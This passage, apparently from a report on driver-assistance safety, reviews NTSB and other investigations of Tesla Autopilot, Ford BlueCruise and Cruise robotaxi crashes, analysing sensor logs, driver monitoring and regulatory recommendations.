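Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a very similar crash killed a 50-year-old man in Delray Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, his Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph when it went under a trailer and lost its roof. The truck had come out of a farm's access road, slowing but not stopping at a stop sign, and was crossing the highway at about 11 mph. *NTSB*, an article on the preliminary data in the trucking magazine Land Line, reported a speed limit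 of 55 mph and no sign that either the driver or Autopilot had tried to avoid the trailer.

The driver at Delray Beach probably had less time. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, so if the truck was about as long as the one at Williston, its front had entered the car's lane roughly three seconds before impact. That is a little too short to stop from 69 mph, but hard braking would have made the impact much slower or given the truck time to clear the lane. An attentive driver might also have noticed earlier that the truck was not stopping at the sign. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to react to inattention caused by overreliance on automation.

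### A fire truck hidden by the car ahead

On 22 January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, even though automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant for hazards such as a stopped vehicle in the same lane. The crew had parked the truck diagonally across the carpool lane, with its emergency lights on, after a crash on the other side of the freeway. Nobody was in the fire truck, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

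The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that the Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before impact, that vehicle moved into the lane to its right to go around the fire truck. The cruise control no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated the car towards the driver's set speed of 80 mph. The system first detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. The automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the car hit the fire truck at 31 mph.

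Engineers call this a cut-out scenario. It is difficult because the car ahead hides the obstacle until a few seconds before a collision. Tesla's AEB also braked only when its radar and camera data agreed, and the company said complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay that agreement. A fire truck parked at an angle may well have had such a shape. Other makers had similar trouble. When the European New Car Assessment Programme tested ten models in 2018, several performed inadequately in scenarios with a stationary vehicle. Tesla's manual warned that cut-outs were a problem "especially" above 50 mph, but this car was travelling at less than half that speed.

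The driver could still have stopped. The car covered 35 metres in its last three seconds. A person who took a second and a half to brake would have needed about 25 metres to stop, even with the car accelerating during that delay. The driver told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness in another lane thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. Phone records rule out a call or text message but would not show whether he was using an app. He told a police officer that the radio had distracted him, but later said he might or might not have been changing it.

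The driver knew that Autopilot did not fully drive the car, and he thought the name inaccurate for that reason. But he had bought the car second-hand six months earlier and had not read the manual, and his only instruction came from a salesman at a Tesla dealership. He found the system reliable and particularly liked using it in carpool lanes, which was sensible because other cars seldom change lanes there. But he does not seem to have known that when a car ahead did change lanes, his own might speed up towards whatever was then in front of it. He also believed he had set the cruise control to 65 mph.

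### The barrier at Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, towards a point where an exit ramp splits off to the left. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the gore, the paved wedge between the ramp and the main lanes, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, an Apple engineer named Walter Huang, died in hospital.

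In this crash Autopilot steered the car into danger, whereas in the other three it failed to respond to something in the car's way. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to "system limitations". Autosteer relies on lane markings, and such a system may treat the painted lines on either side of a gore as the edges of a lane. *NTSB*, an article in the collision-repair magazine FenderBender, reported that the car accelerated into the barrier without a collision warning or automatic braking.

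Fortune (2020) reported that Huang's car had veered towards the same barrier before, which gave him reason to distrust Autopilot there. The NTSB concluded that he nevertheless let the system more or less steer itself as he passed the barrier again, and that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The other drivers had to spot a hazard within a few seconds, but this one was a permanent part of the road, so Huang needed to remember it and be watching when he got there.

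Huang already knew more about what the system could do than a warning in the manual would have told him, so ignorance does not easily explain this crash. Uneventful trips past the barrier may have restored his confidence, or he may not have noticed where he was. At the board's meeting on the crash, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said it was time to stop enabling drivers to "pretend that they have driverless cars". He also criticised Apple for having no policy on distracted driving, and the board addressed recommendations to Apple and eight other makers of portable devices.

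Huang's injuries were worse because an earlier crash had wrecked the crash attenuator, a device in front of the barrier that crumples to absorb an impact. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transport department was slow to repair such equipment. Three weeks after Huang's death, the NTSB told Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it was removing the company as a party to the investigation. The board still used data downloaded from the car.

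### What steering-wheel force can show

Tesla's cars checked whether drivers were engaged by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands is enough to register. If the car at Culver City detected no force for a set time, it displayed a message to hold the wheel. It sounded a chime 15 seconds later, another 10 seconds after that, and a third after 5 more seconds, when it also began slowing to a stop. Any force on the wheel cancelled the warnings and restarted the count.

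On his last trip, the Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes. The car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which went on to the first chime and none to the second. He probably touched the wheel for a few seconds after each warning and then let go. If so, he did all that the software required to keep Autopilot on.

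The 25 seconds that the driver's hands were on the wheel do not directly measure his attention. He could have watched the road for much of the other 36 minutes with his hands in his lap, or looked elsewhere while touching the wheel. The NTSB called steering-wheel torque a poor surrogate for engagement because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel is little indication of where the driver is looking. The better evidence of inattention at Williston is that the driver did nothing when a truck crossed in front of him.

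Torque may not be a good measure of whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. The Culver City driver told investigators that he kept a light touch on the bottom of the wheel, with his hand resting on his knee. He also said that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he held the wheel, which would give a driver a reason not to grip it. His car detected force for 78 seconds in 29 minutes of Autopilot use, and for none of the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. He had an interest in saying that his hand was on the wheel, but a torque sensor could have missed a very light touch.

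The software also allowed long intervals without any detected force before the first warning.

| Autopilot software | Above 45 mph | At lower speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7.1 (Williston) | 1 to 5 minutes | No warning, except on some curves |
| Version 8 (September 2016), on preferred roads | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | 10 minutes at 8 to 45 mph |
| December 2017 version (Culver City), on divided highways | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | 10 minutes at 8 to 25 mph |

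By August 2019, Tesla had cut the warning interval at speeds below 25 mph to two minutes. A car at 74 mph travels about two and a half miles in that time, and the hazards in these crashes developed within seconds. Such a timer can alert a driver who has been inattentive for a long stretch, but it will rarely catch a lapse just before a crash. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in Europe in 2018 was much stricter, requiring a first warning after 15 seconds and deactivation after a minute. The other approach is to monitor the driver instead of the wheel. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 did this with a small infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head position.

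### The recommendations of 2017 and the replies

After the Williston crash, the NTSB made two recommendations to the six companies it identified as selling Level 2 cars: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. Recommendation H-17-41 asked them to build in safeguards that limit automated control to the conditions they had designed it for. H-17-42 asked them to develop better ways to sense how engaged the driver is and to alert a driver who is not engaged. The board also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that makers had put the H-17-41 safeguards in place.

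Tesla already had much of what it needed to implement H-17-41. Its cars used satellite positioning, commercial road data and camera readings of speed signs to identify the type of road. On the undivided road that the Williston driver took, Autopilot limited itself to 5 mph above the speed limit. The software could presumably have used the same information to refuse to switch on. Tesla made a milder change in version 8, which used the type of road to help time the warnings. After three warnings, this version also locked the driver out of Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. When the NTSB published its report in September 2017, Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

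Delray Beach is the clearest case for H-17-41, because a system confined to limited-access roads would not have been steering on a highway that trucks cross from farm roads. The driver would have had to steer the car himself, though he might still have been inattentive. The restriction would not have helped in Culver City or Mountain View, where the drivers were on the kind of freeway Tesla recommended. Better driver monitoring, as in H-17-42, might have helped in those crashes, although in Culver City an alert would have had to come within a few seconds.

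By August 2019, five of the six companies had told the NTSB how their systems kept drivers engaged and what improvements they were considering. The board rated their replies to H-17-42 acceptable but kept the recommendation open for all five, so the rating applies to their plans and does not show that their monitoring worked. Tesla, the sixth company, had not answered. Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB* quotes a board spokesman as saying that this was "not the norm", since most recipients reply within the prescribed 90 days. By the Mountain View meeting in February 2020, Tesla had had the recommendations for 881 days, according to FenderBender. In 2021 Jennifer Homendy, by then the board's chair, complained in a letter to Musk that the company had still not officially responded.

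Tesla did not answer the board, but it did make its warnings more frequent. It says that both Autopilot and its more capable successor, Full Self-Driving, require "fully attentive" drivers, as quoted in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The manual for the Williston car included 16 such warnings in its ten pages on driver assistance, and the NTSB agreed that the drivers at Williston and Culver City had used the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. These instructions make it clear that the driver is supposed to watch the road, but they are a weak safeguard, because the Culver City driver had never read them and Huang had already experienced the failure himself. Hart thought the systems must be designed to work only in suitable circumstances, rather than leaving that decision to the driver.

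### Finding out who was driving

In all four of these crashes, the car's data showed that Autopilot was on. Early accounts of a crash can be wrong about whether Autopilot was on.

On 17 April 2021, a Model S left the road on a curve near Spring, Texas, and hit a tree, killing the owner and his companion. Local authorities said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, which suggested that the men had left Autopilot to drive by itself. Within a month, the NTSB published evidence against their account. Security camera footage from the owner's home shows him getting in on the driver's side and his companion on the passenger side, according to Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge. The car then travelled only 550 feet before leaving the road. The owner could have changed seats on the way, but at 30 mph he would have had about 12 seconds.

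The NTSB also tested a similar car at the site. Autopilot requires both cruise control and Autosteer to be engaged, and investigators could engage cruise control on that stretch of road but not Autosteer (NTSB, 2021). In its final report in 2023, the board concluded that the owner had been driving and attributed the crash to excessive speed and his impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

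In the more recent case, on the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the road turns right. It crossed a lawn and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The 44-year-old driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. He said he was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to an arrest affidavit that Reuters reported. According to the affidavit, the car reached 73 mph, in what the NTSB says was a 30 mph zone, and nobody used the brake in the minute before the crash.

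Tesla disputed his account within days. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and Transport Topics (2026) reported that he said the system was not engaged at the time. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, largely supports Tesla. Data from the car show that the driver overrode Full Self-Driving by pressing the pedal to 100%. However, the board also states that he had engaged the system at the time of the crash. The system could have been both engaged and overridden if pressing the pedal overrides the software's control of speed without switching the whole system off.

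The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) describes the car as "being steered by a human", which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The preliminary report mentions only the accelerator and leaves open who or what was steering. It also does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. If he had lost consciousness with his foot on it, the override was not deliberate. Investigators would then have reason to ask whether the car could have recognised an unresponsive driver, and whether it should have allowed full acceleration on a residential street.

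Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing Tesla. NHTSA has opened its own investigation. The NTSB says it is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not determined a probable cause. If it takes its usual 12 to 24 months, its final report will appear between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

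## The 2026 report on two Ford BlueCruise crashes

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict partial automation to suitable roads and to find a better measure of driver engagement than steering-wheel force. Ford was not among the six because it sold no Level 2 cars then, but its BlueCruise system later did much of what the NTSB had asked. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped highways with entry and exit ramps, which Ford calls Blue Zones, and a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. But in early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

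Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with the original software, BlueCruise 1.0. The NTSB reported on the two crashes together on 31 March 2026.

### Two stopped cars at night

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Investigators could not establish why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

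The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at his speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the assumptions used above for the Tesla crashes, he needed about 130 metres to stop. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." At least one of the Honda's rear lights was on at impact, and its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. A woman in a car ahead did not remember seeing any lights on the Honda, but she changed lanes in time. By her estimate, she passed the Honda at least five seconds before the crash, so her car probably did not block the Ford driver's view of it.

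The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

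How much time the Ford driver had in Philadelphia is less certain. The road curved, and the Elantra was visible from at most 524 feet (160 metres) away, or about five seconds at 71 mph. Stopping from that speed would have taken about 120 metres on the same assumptions, so an alert driver with a clear view had just enough room. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved round the stopped cars moments earlier, and it may have hidden them for part of that time, as the vehicle ahead hid the fire truck in Culver City. Investigators could not tell, because the Ford's module stored only the last two seconds. At 45 mph a driver would have needed only about 60 metres to stop. The board's conclusion that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to react is therefore stronger for San Antonio than for Philadelphia, where it depends partly on the speed the driver had chosen.

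### The 65 mph rule

Both cars were going faster than 65 mph. Above that speed, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving, so it would not have slowed either car even if the sensors had detected the stopped vehicle from far away.

Ford adopted the rule to limit false alarms, which are more likely at long range. At higher speeds, the system must detect obstacles from farther away because the car needs more distance to stop. If cruise control brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², a car needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph but about 186 metres from 75 mph. At the higher speed, the software would have to determine from nearly 200 metres away whether a radar return came from a car in its lane or a sign above it. Ford believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry.

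An owner would have difficulty discovering the rule by driving, because it applies only to vehicles that were already stationary when the sensors first detected them, and these are rare on a highway. When traffic ahead brakes to a halt, the sensors have already registered those cars as moving, so the cruise control can still slow for them. After seeing this for months, an owner could reasonably conclude that the car stops for stopped vehicles.

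The owner's manual would not have helped much, and the NTSB called its information "somewhat conflicting". Ford warned in it that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention the 65 mph rule. Ford also wrote that the separate collision warning and AEB could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, with reduced performance in some conditions, such as at night. But its representatives told the NTSB that, at highway speed and at night, they would not expect any current AEB based on radar and cameras to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it.

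At speeds above 65 mph on a dark highway, the cruise control would not slow for a car that was already stopped, and the AEB probably would not brake for it either. The driver was the only dependable protection, but hands-free mode still worked up to 80 mph.

### What the Philadelphia car detected

The module that stores sensor data recorded nothing in the San Antonio crash, so only the Philadelphia car has a record of what the forward sensors detected. Ford suggested that the San Antonio car had suddenly lost electrical power, although its hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Five times a second, the Philadelphia car's module logged the nearest vehicle that the software placed in the car's path.

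| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle recorded ahead | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 71 metres ahead, 4.7 metres to the right | Moving |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 71 metres ahead, 5.1 metres to the right | Moving |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | – |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 15 metres ahead, 0.5 metres to the left | Stationary |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 8 metres ahead, 0.8 metres to the left | Stationary |
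| 0 | 72.3 | At the point of impact | Stationary |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which by then had swerved into the centre lane. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 64 metres from the Ford, closer than the Genesis, but the Elantra does not appear in the log. For more than a second after the Genesis dropped out of the log, the software recorded no vehicle ahead of the Ford. The Ford sped up by less than 1 mph in this period, possibly because the cruise control was returning to its set speed on an apparently empty road.

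The module saved a picture that the forward camera took one second before impact. Its resolution is very low, but it shows a car in the left lane about 100 feet away and what appears to be a person beside it. The camera software never reported a threat. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar alone. The software rates its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5 and requires a 5 for emergency braking, but it rated the Elantra 0.

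The system requested a collision warning, which requires less certainty than braking, but only in the last fifth of a second before the crash. The module does not record whether the driver received the warning. The car's pedestrian detection could not have helped the man standing beside the Elantra, because it works only up to 50 mph.

The Ford's log shows that it detected the Elantra much later than the Uber in Tempe detected the pedestrian, even though an ordinary car seen from behind is much easier to detect. However, the log covers only the vehicle the software considered to be in the Ford's path. The Ford also tracked other objects, so it may have detected the Elantra earlier without the module saving that data.

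### The tests the car had passed

The Mach-E's collision warning and AEB had done well in independent tests, but at speeds much lower than those in the crashes. The NTSB compared the crash speeds with the highest speeds that three organisations were using to test cars approaching a stopped vehicle when these Fords were built.

| Testing organisation | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program | 45 mph for warnings, 25 mph for AEB |
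| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 25 mph for AEB |
| European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) | About 50 mph |

A car at 75 mph has nine times the energy of one at 25 mph and needs about nine times the distance to brake to a stop. A buyer can therefore infer very little about a car's highway performance from a good result at 25 mph. The Insurance Institute raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP has begun testing cruise control separately, with cars approaching a stationary vehicle at up to about 81 mph, but those tests would not have applied to the 2022 Mach-E.

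American law did not require AEB when Ford built these cars. In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires it. As of March 2026, the deadline for most new cars and light trucks to comply was September 2029. The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night with low-beam headlights. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB must activate, but NHTSA did not specify how much it must slow the car.

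The NTSB calculated how much braking could have reduced the impact speed in San Antonio. A car braking at 1 g from 62 mph must start at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) before a stopped vehicle to avoid it. A car at 74 mph that brakes equally hard from the same point hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. This is close to a simple estimate of √(74² − 62²), or about 40 mph, since equal braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. The board cited a study that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

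FMVSS 127 does not guarantee this result, and the board called the benefit above 62 mph speculative. A car that braked only when the Philadelphia car first logged the Elantra, 0.4 seconds before impact, would still hit it at about 65 mph, even though its AEB would have activated as the standard requires. However, a system that can avoid a stopped car at 62 mph must be able to identify one from at least 45 metres away, and it should often be able to do so at 74 mph too. How carmakers will limit false alarms at those speeds is more uncertain.

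If the Philadelphia driver had been travelling at 45 mph in a car that met the standard, the AEB would have been required to prevent the collision, and the NTSB concludes that both men would have lived. That conclusion may be a little optimistic, because NHTSA based the tests on three ordinary situations, in which the car ahead is stopped, slower or braking. None includes a third vehicle that swerves away and reveals the obstacle late.

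### The camera facing the driver

BlueCruise has a second perception system, which estimates where the driver is looking. Its software sorts the driver's gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the instruments and the central screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windscreen. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets an alert. This is normally a message with a chime, but a driver looking at the instruments gets only the message at first and the chime three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more insistent and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

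A 0.2-second glance at the road normally reset the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five without an alert, and a car at 75 mph covers 160 metres in that time.

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car displays. The monitoring software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

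He had also received two alerts for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The second came early enough for him to stop, since the car was still about 270 metres from the Honda, twice the distance he needed. He apparently looked up, because the system did not escalate to a stronger alert, but he was soon looking at the screen again. A system that required a longer look at the road might have given him time to notice the Honda. He would still have had to recognise that it was stationary, and at a distance a stopped car looks much like a moving one.

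In Philadelphia, the same software classified the driver with high confidence as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. A monitoring camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open. Her left hand is holding a partly visible dark object that looks like a phone.

Investigators tried to reproduce her position in a parked Mach-E in November 2024. When a volunteer looked at a phone held just above the steering wheel, the software consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, it correctly classified him as looking at the instruments. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot capture an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The software can use only the angle of the driver's eyes,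 which is about the same for a raised phone as for the road.

The test used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the driver could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but not that she did. The board considered phone use likely, although her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash. Investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

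Euro NCAP already expects more of these systems in cars that receive its top ratings.

| Behaviour | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's requirements, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
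| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

These requirements are newer than the cars, but regulators could reasonably ask for them now. The San Antonio driver would probably have exceeded the limit for repeated looks away. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which seems slightly too high because it includes all of the look that led to the first alert, and most of that look fell outside the 30 seconds. Counting only the part inside gives 10 to 13 seconds. It is less certain that Euro NCAP's rules would have produced an earlier alert for repeated looks, since two full seconds of watching the road between looks would have reset the count. Its three-second limit for a single look would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds earlier.

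The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA told the board in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest and that the agency had enough expertise to write the standards alone. The agency presented some early research results that November.

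### Alcohol, speed and familiarity

Prosecutors later charged the Philadelphia driver, who was 23 and admitted that she had been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody documented when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her condition while driving. Police found no sign of intoxication in the San Antonio driver.

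Alcohol makes it hard to tell how much the phone mattered. A drunk driver can face the road with open eyes and still fail to react, and Ford did not design the camera to detect impairment or drowsiness. A separate Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering.

The Philadelphia driver was also going 27 mph over the limit, which Ford's software allowed. The Mach-E has an optional feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that uses speed signs and map data to adjust the car's speed to the limit. BlueCruise did not require it to be on. Even with it on, a driver could set the car to go up to 20 mph over the limit, which meant up to 65 mph in this work zone. If drivers kept their hands on the wheel, BlueCruise could steer at up to 113 mph.

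The NTSB inferred that the Philadelphia driver had not switched on the intelligent version, because the car was travelling faster than 65 mph. This assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs, as the board thought it should have been able to. Ford's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, so if the camera had missed the signs, the system would have allowed 75 mph and could have been on. Ford did not design the car to record the system's status or the limit it had detected, so whether the system was on remains unknown.

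The board wrote that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, but its formal findings rule out inexperience only for San Antonio. The evidence for that crash is good, because the driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about BlueCruise afterwards. The evidence for Philadelphia is much weaker. Investigators never interviewed the driver and could not determine how much she had used the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname.

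A driver can also be familiar with BlueCruise without knowing about the 65 mph rule, which was not in the manual. The NTSB argues more broadly that experience may make matters worse, because drivers learn which situations the system usually handles, such as a straight road with little traffic, and pay less attention there. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, explained in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles* that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane centring because "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted".

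### Recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB praised several of Ford's choices. Ford restricted hands-free driving to Blue Zones, so it did not have to rely on drivers to pick suitable roads, although they could still use the hands-on mode almost anywhere with clear lane markings. The board considered a camera that tracks the driver's gaze better than measuring steering-wheel force alone. It also approved of letting drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off, which may help keep them involved.

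The report made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles. The first is to improve driver monitoring so that it responds to accumulated short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and alerts drivers early enough to keep their glances away from the road short. The second is to require AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is engaged and to set tighter speed tolerances that account for the system's abilities and the road's complexity. In the cars that crashed, drivers could turn AEB off and keep using BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so.

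The board asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with better crash recording and reporting. It also repeated an earlier call for technology that can stop or limit a drunk driver. Congress had ordered a rule on this by November 2024, but NHTSA was still analysing public comments in 2026. The Department of Transportation was to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days.

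Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously. Its spokeswoman, quoted in Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, said that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". The first statement is broadly fair, apart from the module that failed to record in San Antonio, but it does not answer the board, which mostly criticized how Ford had designed the system to work. The second needs qualifying, because in San Antonio it was the driver of the stopped Honda who had been drinking, and the Ford's driver was sober but still failed to react.

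Ford also said the board had not found AEB or the intelligent cruise control to be a factor in either crash. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the board listed AEB's failure to respond as a contributing factor in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing factor in Philadelphia.

Ford had already made one of the recommended changes. According to Noble, BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later work only when automatic emergency braking is switched on. But Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

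The report does not specifically recommend that Ford change the 65 mph rule or explain it in the manual. Its proposal for maximum speeds comes closest. If regulators allowed hands-free driving only at speeds at which the car had braked for a stopped vehicle in tests, the 2022 Mach-E's limit would be about 50 mph, too slow for most of the highways on which Ford offers the feature. Ford plans to introduce a Level 3 system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, so Ford will no longer be able to rely on them to notice a stopped car.

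## Inquiries into driverless taxis: Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis already operate with no one at the wheel to notice what the software misses. When the software is uncertain, the car must stop, act without human help or request help from a remote worker. American investigators have examined all three responses in cases involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

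### How a Cruise taxi lost track of a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof for more than a second, and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

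Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical cause. In January 2024, Cruise published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and drew safety lessons that both firms had treated as outside their scope.

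| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | Taxi's software loses her track; later detections are intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
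| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Taxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | Taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | Taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The taxi's software had tracked the woman correctly for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi itself hit her, the software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's route. It did not assess whether two other road users might hit each other, or where the person might end up if they did.

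The taxi also sped up for the whole 2.6 seconds that she was in its lane. Its model correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the taxi arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise.

Cruise's software had one clear advantage over Uber's in Tempe, in that it did not need a stable label for an object before braking. It braked because something was in the road ahead, which it treated as a possible person. But it ordered braking half a second after the pedestrian landed, and the taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her. A pedestrian tumbling off a car's roof is very hard to track. Koopman argues only that software which has just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away should assume she is still nearby.

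Exponent wrote that the taxi's collision with the pedestrian "may not have been avoidable" even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. If the taxi had braked when the Nissan hit her, two seconds earlier, it would have stopped well short of her.

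Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian. It added a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds, typical for an unexpected hazard at night, to a braking time of just over a second, and the total exceeded the 2.9 seconds available. Exponent's calculation, like the NTSB's for Tempe, doesn't account for the extra time a braking car takes to reach the same spot. The logged speeds put the taxi about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. A car braking from 17.6 mph at 7 m/s² stops in less than 5 metres, so a driver would have had about 2.4 seconds to react. By this rough estimate, a driver at the quick end of Exponent's range would have avoided her.

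Koopman objects that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. It accepted that the taxi could accelerate towards a pedestrian because a computer can predict her movements precisely, but it judged the failure to stop by what an ordinary human driver could have done.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

The initial impact was largely the Nissan driver's doing. The taxi's next movement was not, and it probably made the woman's injuries much worse.

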